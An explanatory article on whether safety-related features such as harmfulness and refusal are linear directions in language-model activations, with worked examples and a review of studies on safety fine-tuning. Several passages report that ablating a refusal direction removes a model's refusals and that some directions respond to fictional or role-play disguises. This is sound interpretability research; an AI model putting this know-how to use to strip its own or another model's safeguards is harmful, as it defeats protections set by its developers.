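# Safety-related feature directions in language models: whether they stay linear across layers, and where linearity fails

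## What it means for a feature to be a linear direction

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. For each token, the network holds a list of numbers, usually several thousand, which it revises many times before making a prediction. Much of the work in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such networks, rests on the idea that a property such as "this request is harmful" or "this statement is false" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. The further a list lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. If this idea holds, a developer can check for the property by computing a weighted sum of the numbers, and can change the model's behaviour by adding a vector to them.

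This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They found that the papers do not all use it in the same sense, and that many apply a result from one part of a network to another without checking that it still holds. A model has dozens of layers, and a direction that represents "harmful" at one layer may not represent anything at the next.

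### Reading and writing along a direction

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector of d numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. With hₗ for the vector that a token has when it reaches layer l, and fₗ for whatever layer l computes,

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits this into two additions. An attention block first adds information from earlier tokens (so fₗ also depends on their vectors, which the formula leaves out), and a feed-forward block then adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. A layer can remove what earlier layers added only by adding its negative.

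An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. A feature is a property of the input or the upcoming output that the activations encode.

Suppose that d is 2 and that a model has read four prompts. At some layer, the harmful prompts A and B have the activations (8, 2) and (0, 8), and the harmless prompts C and D have (5, −2) and (−3, 4). No threshold on either coordinate alone separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. In order of the first coordinate, the prompts run D, B, C, A, which alternates between harmless and harmful, and the order by the second coordinate alternates too. The harmful activations average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1), so the difference-in-means direction is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector along it is u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of A onto u is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.4. B also projects to 6.4, while C and D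 both project to 1.4, so any threshold between 1.4 and 6.4 separates the two kinds of prompt.

A linear probe is another way to find a feature's direction. It is a classifier that computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation h plus a constant, and it learns w and b from labelled examples. The boundary it places between the two groups of examples is flat, and w is perpendicular to it.

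In the example, u works well as w, but difference-in-means and probing need not agree. Difference-in-means uses only the averages, while a probe is trained to find the boundary that makes the fewest mistakes. Doubling the second coordinate of all four activations loses no information, and the weights (0.6, 0.4) still give 6.4 for harmful prompts and 1.4 for harmless ones. But the difference in means becomes (3, 8), and along that direction D projects to 6.44 and A to 6.55, so the two groups nearly touch. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule that when a matrix M transforms the activations, a displacement v becomes Mv but probe weights w become (M⁻¹)ᵀw. Both are lists of d numbers, and researchers routinely treat them as the same kind of object, which is safe only under a stated choice of geometry.

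Reading a feature shows that the information is there. To find out whether the model does anything with it, an experimenter has to change the activation. Steering adds a vector v multiplied by a steering strength α:

h′ = h + αv

With v = (3, 4) and α = 1, the harmless prompt C moves from (5, −2) to (8, 2), which is exactly where the harmful prompt A lies. Every later layer will treat that token as it would have treated A's. Ablation removes the component along a unit direction u instead:

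h′ = h − (h·u)u

Now A and C are both at (4.16, −3.12), and B and D are both at (−3.84, 2.88), so no later step can distinguish harmful from harmless. If the model's output changes accordingly, the direction mattered. A null result is weaker evidence, because a model with thousands of dimensions may hold the same information along another direction that the ablation leaves intact (see *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*, 2026).

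### Weak, strong and causal forms of the hypothesis

In the formulation popularized in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lewis Smith distinguishes two readings of this claim in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak reading is that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, and the strong reading is that all of them are.

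Smith regards the weak form as well supported but the strong form as speculative, because the many known linear features were found with linear methods, which can miss nonlinear ones. He also doubts that everything a network "knows" has a vector. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small mechanisms in its circuitry, with no activation that represents the rule. Lee and colleagues go further and treat the strong form as already facing counterexamples, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week. They criticize the weak form as nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not among the "some" that the claim covers.

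In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked what "linear" would have to mean for a concept that can vary while everything else stays fixed, such as male versus female. They distinguished the following claims.

- Subspace: the differences between paired words ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") all point the same way.
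- Measurement: a linear probe on the model's representation gives the probability of the concept's value, on a log-odds scale.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

These are not obviously the same claim. Park and colleagues proved that they hang together, and the core of the argument fits in a few lines. At its last step a language model has turned the context x into a vector λ(x), and it has a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Take the ratio for two words, and the normalising constant cancels:

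log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The log-odds of one word over another are linear in λ(x). If all the male–female differences lie along one vector, the product of that vector with λ(x) gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. The subspace claim therefore implies the measurement claim. Intervention requires a second vector, which has a positive product with the male–female direction and a zero product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of it. Adding that vector to λ(x) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing, for example, the odds of "king" relative to "King".

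The reading vector and the writing vector generally differ. Park and colleagues found a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, under which they coincide. It replaces the ordinary dot product of a and b with aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues also showed that one can stretch and shear the word vectors without changing any output probability, provided the context vectors are changed to compensate. Training alone therefore does not determine the angles between word directions, or the cosine similarities used to compare them.

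Their experiments used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 27 concepts, among them verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translations between languages. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the word pairs lined up with their common direction far better than random pairs did. In the context "Long live the", adding more and more of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

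This method is hard to apply to safety-related features because it needs pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept. Nguyen and Leng observe in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) that truthfulness has no such pairs. Refusal and deception do not appear to have them either.

### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

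A second gap is that the derivation above does not cover intermediate layers, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. It works because only a dot product and a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, separate λ(x) from the output. An activation halfway through the network still has to pass through many layers of attention and non-linear feed-forward computation, so the log-odds of two words can depend on it in almost any way.

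*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known explanation of why training should produce linear features. It studies a simplified setting in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the context and the next word. When the context establishes that a person is male, the model has to make "queen" very unlikely relative to "king", and the same applies to every other pair of words that differ only in that concept. Each pair therefore poses the same two-way classification problem, in which the difference between the two word vectors must have a positive product with one kind of context vector and a negative product with the other. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, solves such problems by moving towards the direction with the widest margin. There is only one such direction, so with the context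 vectors fixed, the cosine between any two of the difference vectors tends to 1. This argument, too, covers only the product of a final context vector with a word vector.

Experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues summarise work by Agarwal, Navani and Barez on hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes that separate true statements from false ones peak in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested, and non-linear probes do worse than linear ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a truth classifier that reaches 94 percent accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. But most of the non-linear features in Lee and colleagues' collection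 come from the last layer, where linearity should, in theory, be most likely to hold.

The pattern has exceptions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares cases in which Qwen3-1.7B refuses a question with cases in which it gives a wrong answer. Accuracy at telling these cases apart rises through to the deepest block, whereas accuracy at telling whether an answer is correct peaks mid-network. Features tied to the form of a reply may develop in later layers than features about its content, but results from one small model are not enough to establish this.

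The layer where a probe's accuracy peaks may not be the layer that builds the feature. The residual stream is a running sum, so a probe may succeed at layer 20 because of something that layer 8 wrote and no later layer disturbed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore looks for the layer where the probe's score rises most steeply, which is where the model is building the feature, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy. Such retention would explain why accuracy stays high once it has risen, but not why it falls again towards the output. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

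### A definition that can fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. There is an answer only for a stated model M, a location l inside it, a feature f and a dataset D. On their definition the model represents the feature linearly at that location if there exist a W and a b such that

E[ loss( W·hₗ(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

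Here x is an input, such as a prompt, and hₗ(x) is model M's activation for x at location l. The linear guess is W·hₗ(x) + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant shift. W has one row if the feature is a single number and more rows otherwise. The correct value of the feature is y(x), and the loss penalizes the distance between the guess and y(x). E is the average over the dataset D, and ε is the largest average loss the researcher will accept and still call the feature linear.

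With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is one minus the accuracy. A probe with 94 percent accuracy passes at ε = 0.06 and fails at ε = 0.05, so the claim is refutable only if ε is specified.

Experimenters can miss a linear representation if they first look for the wrong feature. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Lee and colleagues report that when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to read whether a square held a black or a white stone, accuracy was 62 to 75 percent. The same kind of probe reached 99 percent when trained to read whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

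It also matters where in the model the activations are read. In Pythia, a family of open models, the standard software option for saving activations returns the final block's state after a last normalisation step, whereas an ablation changes the state before that step. *Refit the Probe* notes that its probe and its intervention therefore used different vectors at this one layer.

A weakness of this condition is that it allows W = 0. If nine in ten prompts are harmless, a probe that ignores the activation and always answers "harmless" has an error of 0.1, so at ε = 0.1 every layer of every model would count as having a linear feature. A sensible ε must be well below the error of that constant guess. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* plots its accuracies against majority baselines for this reason.

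The error condition covers only half of the definition, the step from input to activation, which Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation. The other half covers use, the step from activation to output. After a stated intervention on the activation, such as steering, the model's behaviour has to change in the way the feature predicts. A direction can meet either condition without meeting the other. Adding αv to an activation raises its dot product with v by α times the squared length of v, at any layer and in any model, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then behaves differently. Conversely, Ferrando and colleagues give the standard warning that a highly accurate probe shows only a correlation.

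Reading and use are still related in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined steering on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and found it more reliable where the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector.

### A direction that turns, and the six questions

The definition applies to one location at a time, so it doesn't require W at layer 10 to resemble W at layer 11. A feature can satisfy it at every layer even if its direction changes from each layer to the next. For example, with the same four prompts, each layer could rotate every activation by a quarter-turn. It would do this by adding its output to the activation, and for prompt A the first layer's output would be (−10, 6).

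| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | (8, 2) | (−2, 8) | (−8, −2) |
| B (harmful) | (0, 8) | (−8, 0) | (0, −8) |
| C (harmless) | (5, −2) | (2, 5) | (−5, 2) |
| D (harmless) | (−3, 4) | (−4, −3) | (3, −4) |
| Difference in means | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (−3, −4) |

At each layer, projection onto that layer's own direction gives 6.4 for the harmful prompts and 1.4 for the harmless ones, with zero error. But the cosine similarity between the directions at layers 1 and 2 is 0, and between layers 1 and 3 it is −1. Applying the layer 1 probe at layer 2 would give 5.2 for A and C and −4.8 for B and D, misclassifying half the prompts. Steering with the vector (3, 4) would also fail to raise the harmfulness reading of C at the later layers. It leaves the reading at 1.4 at layer 2 and lowers it by 5 at layer 3.

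A direction that turns from one layer to the next is consistent with every form of the hypothesis above. It does refute a further claim that people often attach to the hypothesis, that one vector works for the whole network. Yao and colleagues point out that, in general, carrying a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map between the two spaces. In this example the correct map is the quarter-turn, and the identity map, which copies the numbers across unchanged, gives the wrong direction.

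There is reason to expect real layers to turn directions less sharply than in this example. The residual stream is a sum, so the difference in means at the next layer equals the current difference in means plus the difference between the layer's average outputs for harmful and harmless prompts. A layer can rotate the direction by 90 degrees only if the difference in outputs is at least as long as the current difference in means. In the example, the difference in outputs is (−7, −1), which has length 7.1, and the current difference in means has length 5. A layer whose average outputs differ little between harmful and harmless prompts can turn the direction only a little, though small turns can add up over many layers.

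The word "linear" thus covers at least six different questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others.

1. Can a linear probe read the feature at a given layer? This is the error condition of Lee and colleagues.
2. Does the direction stay the same from layer to layer? The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the directions at different layers.
3. Does the sign stay the same? Between layers 1 and 3 of the example the feature keeps to the same line but swaps its ends, so a vector that pushed towards "harmful" now pushes away from it.
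4. Does the effect keep growing as one extends the direction? The projection grows with α for ever. The model's behaviour may level off, or its text may fall apart.
5. Is one dimension enough? Refusal, for example, might need several directions, each of which changes the behaviour separately.
6. Is the feature curved? Seven weekdays on a circle pass the error condition with no error at all, given a probe with a row of weights for each day, and yet no straight line through the space puts them in their cyclic order.

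## What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model: the safety residual space

A probe or a difference in means compares two groups of prompts inside one model. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in several ways, the resulting direction mixes those differences, and nobody can separate them using the direction alone. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the same prompts through a model before and after safety fine-tuning, which is extra training that teaches a finished model which requests to refuse. The paper calls the resulting changes in activations the safety residual space. "Residual" here refers to the difference between the two versions of the model, not to the residual stream.

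### Two ways of training the model to refuse

Pan and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that already refused some harmful requests. It has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They trained it in two ways on the same set of 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts disguised the request, for example as fiction or as a role for the model to play.

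Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the model on one correct output for each prompt. Pan and colleagues describe this output for harmful prompts as a refusal in one place and as the label "unsafe" in another, a difference that matters for the last layer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the model two responses to each prompt and trains it to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred response was a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless ones. Both methods used a single pass through the data in batches of 24, or about 108 updates. Refusal accuracy, measured on both harmful and harmless test prompts, rose to 90 percent.

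Pan and colleagues then recorded every layer's activation in both models at the position of the first generated token. By then the model has read the whole prompt and is beginning its answer. Each prompt therefore gives one pair of vectors per layer, x from the original model and T(x) from the fine-tuned one.

### Fitting the change with a matrix

The next step is to look for a matrix W and a constant vector b that turn each x into the corresponding T(x) as accurately as possible. They are the ones that minimize

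E ‖T(x) − (Wx + b)‖²

A map of the form Wx + b is called affine. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, and b would be zero. Subtracting x from both sides gives the change itself:

T(x) − x ≈ (W − I)x + b

The four prompts of the previous section can serve as an example. The harmful prompts A and B had the activations (8, 2) and (0, 8), and the harmless prompts C and D had (5, −2) and (−3, 4). Suppose that fine-tuning moves A to (10, 0.5) and B to (2, 6.5) and leaves C and D alone. One affine map does this exactly, with b = (−0.56, 0.42) and

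W − I = [0.24, 0.32; −0.18, −0.24]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The numbers in this matrix explain little as they stand. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W − I = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each term projects the activation onto an input direction q, multiplies the result by the singular value σ, and moves the activation by that amount along an output direction p. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, and the singular values run from largest to smallest. The example has only one term, with σ₁ = 0.5, q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and p₁ = (0.8, −0.6). The harmful prompts project to 6.4 on q₁, which moves them 3.2 along p₁. The harmless ones project to 1.4, which moves them 0.7. The constant b then moves every prompt back by 0.7 along p₁, so the harmless prompts end where they began and the harmful ones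 end up 2.5 further along p₁.

Pan and colleagues keep the input directions and label them by layer and rank, so L14-C2 is the second direction at layer 14. The first direction at each layer, which they call dominant, is the one along which the original activation most influences the change. The activation then moves in the direction p₁. These two directions can differ, and in the example they are perpendicular. The decomposition does not determine which end of a direction is positive, because reversing both p and q leaves their product unchanged.

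Keeping only W − I also discards b. If fine-tuning had moved all four prompts by (2, −1.5), W would equal I and the method would find no directions, even if the move made the model refuse everything.

Experiments are needed to determine whether a given direction in W − I does anything. Pan and colleagues argue that every such direction must help with the training goal, because removing a useless one would leave the model's score on the training objective unchanged, which they take to contradict the assumption that training had converged. This is not a contradiction, since two models with equal scores can both be optimal, and one of them may contain a useless direction. It is safer to claim, as they also do, that a feature the original model already had, such as the recognition of toxic content, may be missing from W − I because it did not need to change during training.

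### Counting directions with effective rank

In a real model W − I has thousands of singular values, most of them small but few exactly zero. Effective rank counts only those that matter. For a threshold τ, such as 0.9, it is the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up at least that share of the total:

k = min { r : (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ }

Take a matrix with four singular values.

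| Direction | σ | σ² | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 72% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The effective rank is 1 at τ = 0.7, 2 at τ = 0.9 and 3 at τ = 0.95. Multiplying all four values by ten leaves these ranks unchanged, so an effective rank of 1 may describe a very small change or a very large one. The effective rank can also fall when none of the values shrink. If the first value doubles to 12 and the others stay the same, the first direction alone accounts for 91 percent of the total, and the effective rank at τ = 0.9 drops from 2 to 1.

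Pan and colleagues describe these shares as shares of the variance in the activation change, which is correct only if the original activations vary equally along every input direction. Suppose the singular values are 3 and 1, which gives the first direction a share of 90 percent. If the activations have a variance of 1 along the first input direction and 81 along the second, the change has a variance of 9 × 1 = 9 from the first and 1 × 81 = 81 from the second. The second direction then accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the change.

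### How the effective rank varies by layer

Under supervised training, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers at all the thresholds that Pan and colleagues report. It then rose, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. Under DPO, it kept rising until the last layer. With both methods, every layer had a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones, which is why Pan and colleagues call the safety residual space approximately "low-rank linear".

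They take the flat start to mean that safety training neither adds nor strengthens directions in the early layers. Accumulation across layers could explain part of the pattern. The residual stream is a running sum, so the change at layer 20 includes whatever fine-tuning did to the outputs of all earlier layers. The rank could therefore climb with depth even if each layer contributed only one new direction.

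Pan and colleagues conjecture that the endings differ because the preference data led to more varied outputs. If the supervised targets were the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the return to rank 1 would reflect the format of the answer rather than anything about refusal. The last activation at this position determines the first output token, and the log-odds between two tokens depend on a single direction, as Park, Choe and Veitch derived. A supervised run with written refusals as targets would distinguish between the two explanations.

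All of these measurements come from one model. Pan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, but their figures for those two show how harmful the answers were, not the effective rank. They expect the rank to rise with larger models and more varied training data.

In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) applied the same kind of count to a broader change, the difference between a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and the chat model its developer made from it. The prompt format can distort this result. Chat models normally receive prompts inside a template with special markers, while base models receive plain text, and comparing the two in their usual formats inflated the effective rank measured for Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 3.9. Pan and colleagues largely avoid this problem because both of their models are chat models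 and can take identical input.

With the template applied to both models, Nakamura needed an average of 12 directions per layer to capture 95 percent of the change on 200 harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, 17 in Gemma 2 9B and 16 in Qwen 2.5 7B. After subtracting the average change from each prompt's change, Nakamura needed between 76 and 80 for all three. The change was therefore concentrated in few directions mainly because all the prompts shared one shift, the kind that an affine fit puts into b.

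The rank also changed differently across layers depending on the model. In Qwen it rose from 5 at layer 13 to 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24, whereas in Llama it fell from 19 at layer 14 to 13 at layer 18. A low rank is not specific to safety. When Nakamura measured ordinary contrasts in Llama (English against French, and questions against statements), roughly 32 to 35 of 4,096 directions explained 95 percent of the variance.

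### The dominant direction compared with a probe

To test whether the dominant direction is related to refusal, Pan and colleagues used it as the weights of a linear classifier to distinguish refusals from compliant answers. They compared it with a probe vector trained for the same task. In the later layers both were highly accurate, even though the SVD used no refusal labels. In the early layers the probe was more accurate. They suggest that the probe picks up subtle early signs of harmfulness, which would fit their point that features the model had before fine-tuning need not appear in W − I.

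They also tried each of the first 100 directions at every layer and kept the most accurate, which came closer to the probe. Picking the best of 100 inflates the result, but selection alone cannot explain it, because the same procedure failed when they took the candidates from the activations themselves instead of from the change in activations.

Yet all of these directions had a cosine similarity near zero with the probe. Two perpendicular directions can still predict the same thing. If harmful prompts lie near (5, 5) and harmless ones near (1, 1), either coordinate alone separates them. Pan and colleagues conclude that the probe is an aggregate of several safety directions, but the cosines are also consistent with most of the probe lying outside these directions. The squares of a vector's cosines with a set of perpendicular directions add up to the share of its squared length that lies in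 their span. If the probe had a cosine of 0.05 with each of 100 such directions, they would account for only a quarter of its squared length.

Nakamura found a much closer match in the same family of models. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts raised the cosine between Llama's main direction of change and the difference-in-means refusal direction from 0.34 to 0.77. The results may differ because Nakamura looked at the p vectors of the decomposition, which are the directions in which activations move, whereas Pan and colleagues looked at the q vectors. The two studies also examined different kinds of training.

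Pan and colleagues tested whether the model uses the dominant direction at layer 25, L25-C1, by removing it during generation. The fine-tuned model lost its ability to refuse, but its other abilities seem to have survived. They measured perplexity on answers to ordinary instructions, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better. Perplexity was 7.10 for the original model, 6.59 after supervised fine-tuning and 7.04 after the removal. DPO on its own raised it to 8.42.

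### Smaller directions for fiction and role-play

The smaller directions have no labels, so Pan and colleagues had to find out what they respond to. One common method, the logit lens, compares a direction with the model's output vectors for words. For L14-C2 it gave "safety", "help" and "happy", which is not very informative. A direction in the middle of the network need not resemble any word's output vector.

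They adapted a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from a quantity inside the network and works backwards, dividing the quantity among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. In their version, the quantity is the squared length of an activation's projection onto a chosen direction. It can be distributed over the prompt's tokens to show what activates the direction, or over an earlier layer's directions to show where it comes from.

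The table lists the highest-scoring tokens from a prompt in which Pan and colleagues combined a harmful topic with a fictional study and a role for the model. The last column gives each direction's average relevance to L25-C1 over the training prompts.

| Direction | Most relevant tokens | Relevance to L25-C1 |
|---|---|---|
| L14-C1 | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
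| L14-C5 | "Chat", "G", "PT" | 0.094 |
| L14-C6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |
| L15-C1 | "PT", "divisive", "ideologies", "safety" | 0.582 |

The dominant directions at layers 14 and 15 respond largely to the harmful topic and contribute most to the dominant direction at layer 25. L14-C2 responds to fictional framing, and L14-C5 responds to the name ChatGPT, which is common in role-playing prompts. The smaller directions' scores are at most about a fifth of L14-C1's.

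The negative relevance score of L14-C2 means that the projection onto L25-C1 becomes shorter. It does not show whether that projection is positive or negative, because the score is based on squared length, which is the same for a projection of 3 and a projection of −3. Pan and colleagues interpret the score as a sign that fictional framing makes refusal less likely, but the effect on refusal depends on which end of the direction goes with refusing.

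Relevance scores also depend on the method's rules for dividing up relevance, so an intervention is a better test. Pan and colleagues removed L14-C6, which disrupted the model's refusal of one family of disguised requests but left its handling of the other families intact. This is good evidence that at least one small direction has a distinct function. Perplexity was 7.32 after removing L14-C6 and 7.04 after removing the dominant direction, so the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much else depends on a direction. Nakamura reached a similar conclusion about refusal after finding that, in Llama, removing only the direction with the second-largest singular value had almost no effect on refusal.

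Relevance scores between neighbouring layers show that a direction in the early layers draws on several directions from the layer before, while a direction in the later layers mostly continues its own predecessor. For example, L20-C1 gets most of its relevance from L19-C1. After layer 15, the accuracy of predicting refusal stops rising, but the singular values of the main directions and the log-likelihood of the correct prediction continue to grow. Log-likelihood can rise without a gain in accuracy when the classifier gives more probability to answers it already gets right. The later layers therefore seem to strengthen a distinction that the model has already made by layer 15.

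### Whether these directions belong to safety alone

A direction can be necessary for refusal and still serve other purposes. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters for a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) used only for safety, and found none.

Most of the evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues concerns the models' weights rather than their activations. They applied SVD to the difference in weights between each base model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along the top directions. That part improved mathematics and increased harmfulness more than an equally large part along random directions did. Any training thus appears to have a large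 effect along the top directions. The updates from mathematics and from harmful data also overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update.

For activations, they gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics and two of harmful text. For each dataset they found the smallest set of directions that held a given share of the activations' squared length, the same rule as in effective rank. With these directions as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂, which have k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap of two datasets is

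‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. In the layers between 65 and 90 percent of the way through the network, the two harmful datasets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is "not linearly separable". The overlap in their activation experiment tests whether harmful prompts occupy directions that other prompts do not. It does not show that a linear probe would fail to separate the two classes. In the four-prompt example, A and B together span the whole plane, and so do C and D, so the overlap is 1. Yet projection onto (0.6, 0.8) separates the two pairs perfectly.

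The finding that the directions are not exclusive limits what Pan and colleagues can claim. They found the directions by comparing models before and after safety training, which shows that safety training changes how a model uses them, but not that nothing else does. Perplexity on ordinary instructions is a coarse check for side effects, because a model might keep a low perplexity while getting worse at, say, mathematics.

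### Testing whether the change is linear

A low effective rank and accurate prediction of refusal do not establish that safety fine-tuning changes activations linearly, because the method assumes a linear form. Pan and colleagues state that they treat the feature directions as linear and ignore the non-linear error, the part of T(x) that Wx + b misses. The effective rank describes the singular values of the fitted W − I, which this error does not affect.

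Suppose that four prompts have projections of 0, 1, 2 and 3 onto some direction q. Fine-tuning leaves the first three alone and moves the fourth by 4 units along another direction p, after which the model refuses it. This is a threshold effect, so it is not linear. The best affine fit predicts movements of 1.2 times the projection minus 0.8, which gives −0.8, 0.4, 1.6 and 2.8. The fitted matrix has a single non-zero singular value, 1.2, so its effective rank is 1 whatever cutoff is used, and any dividing line between 2 and 3 on q predicts refusal perfectly. But the fit's squared errors add up to 4.8, against 12 for the total variation in the movements, so it leaves 40 percent of that variation unexplained. Nakamura makes the general point that a non-linear computation spread over many parts of a network will test as low-rank if it writes its result into a few directions.

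With real activations, the fit is also underdetermined. Each of the 4,096 output coordinates has 4,097 unknowns (a row of W and one entry of b), but the training set supplies at most 2,600 equations, one per prompt. An affine map can therefore generally reproduce every recorded change exactly, however non-linear the true change is, just as a straight line can pass through any two points on a curve, so a small error on the training prompts would not be evidence of linearity. Many matrices with different singular values can do this, and the measured spectrum depends partly on which one the fitting procedure selects.

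A fair test would fit W and b on some prompts and measure the error on others, preferably with many more prompts than coordinates. The natural score is the share of the change that the fit explains:

1 − E‖T(x) − (Wx + b)‖² / E‖T(x) − x − m‖²

where m is the average change. The denominator matters. A short fine-tuning run may move activations only slightly, in which case simply predicting T(x) = x would look excellent beside the size of T(x) itself, while explaining none of the change. The threshold example scores 0.6, though on the very prompts used for the fit.

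The next step is to train a small non-linear network on the same pairs and test it on the same held-out prompts. If it explains clearly more than the affine map, the affine map is missing some non-linear structure. If it does no better, the affine map is at least as good as any description that network could find. Neither result would show whether what the affine map misses affects behaviour. To test that, an experimenter could replace T(x) with Wx + b inside the fine-tuned model and check whether it still refuses the same prompts.

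Until someone makes these comparisons, the results support a linear description as a useful summary, because it yields directions that predict refusal. Removing two of these directions changed refusal as expected. Pan and colleagues mention that some directions occasionally flip between layers, and that extending feature directions too far makes the generated text worse.

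## How a feature's direction turns from layer to layer

A probe trained at one layer works at a later layer only if the activations there still separate along roughly the same direction. How far a feature's direction turns depends on what the layers in between add to the residual stream.

### How additions turn a direction

The update rule hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ) carries over to the difference in means dₗ, as the first section noted in words:

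dₗ₊₁ = dₗ + gₗ

where gₗ is the layer's average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. The equation is exact, however non-linear the layer may be.

Part of gₗ lies along dₗ and part lies perpendicular to it. Call the signed length of the first part a and the length of the second part b. As long as ‖dₗ‖ + a is positive, the direction turns by an angle θ with

tan θ = b / (‖dₗ‖ + a)

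The parallel part cannot turn the direction by itself, but it affects how far the perpendicular part turns it. If b is half the length of dₗ and a is zero, the direction turns 27 degrees. If the layer also erases half of dₗ, the same b turns it 45 degrees. A layer that more than cancels dₗ can reverse the direction's sign (see the next section).

Now suppose that each layer adds a difference as long as the original d₀ and perpendicular to d₀ and to every difference added before it. After k layers, the difference in means is a sum of k + 1 mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, so it is √(k + 1) times as long as d₀ and its cosine with d₀ is 1/√(k + 1).

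| Layers passed | Cosine with the original direction | Cosine with the previous layer's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The last column shows that the direction turns less at each step, even though each layer writes as much as the one before, because the sum it adds to keeps getting longer. A direction can therefore appear to settle late in a network without any change in how much the layers write. In this example, multiplying the cosines between neighbouring layers gives the cosine between the first and last directions (0.71 × 0.82 × 0.87 = 0.50). If every step had a cosine of 0.9, which looks fairly stable, and the cosines multiplied in the same way, the cosine between the first and last directions would fall to 0.28 after twelve steps.

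An old probe can still work when the cosine is low. In the table's scenario, no layer removes d₀, so the harmful and harmless averages stay as far apart along d₀ as they started. The old probe fails if later layers erase that component, as in the quarter-turn example of the first section, or if they add so much unrelated variation along it that the groups overlap. The cosine alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

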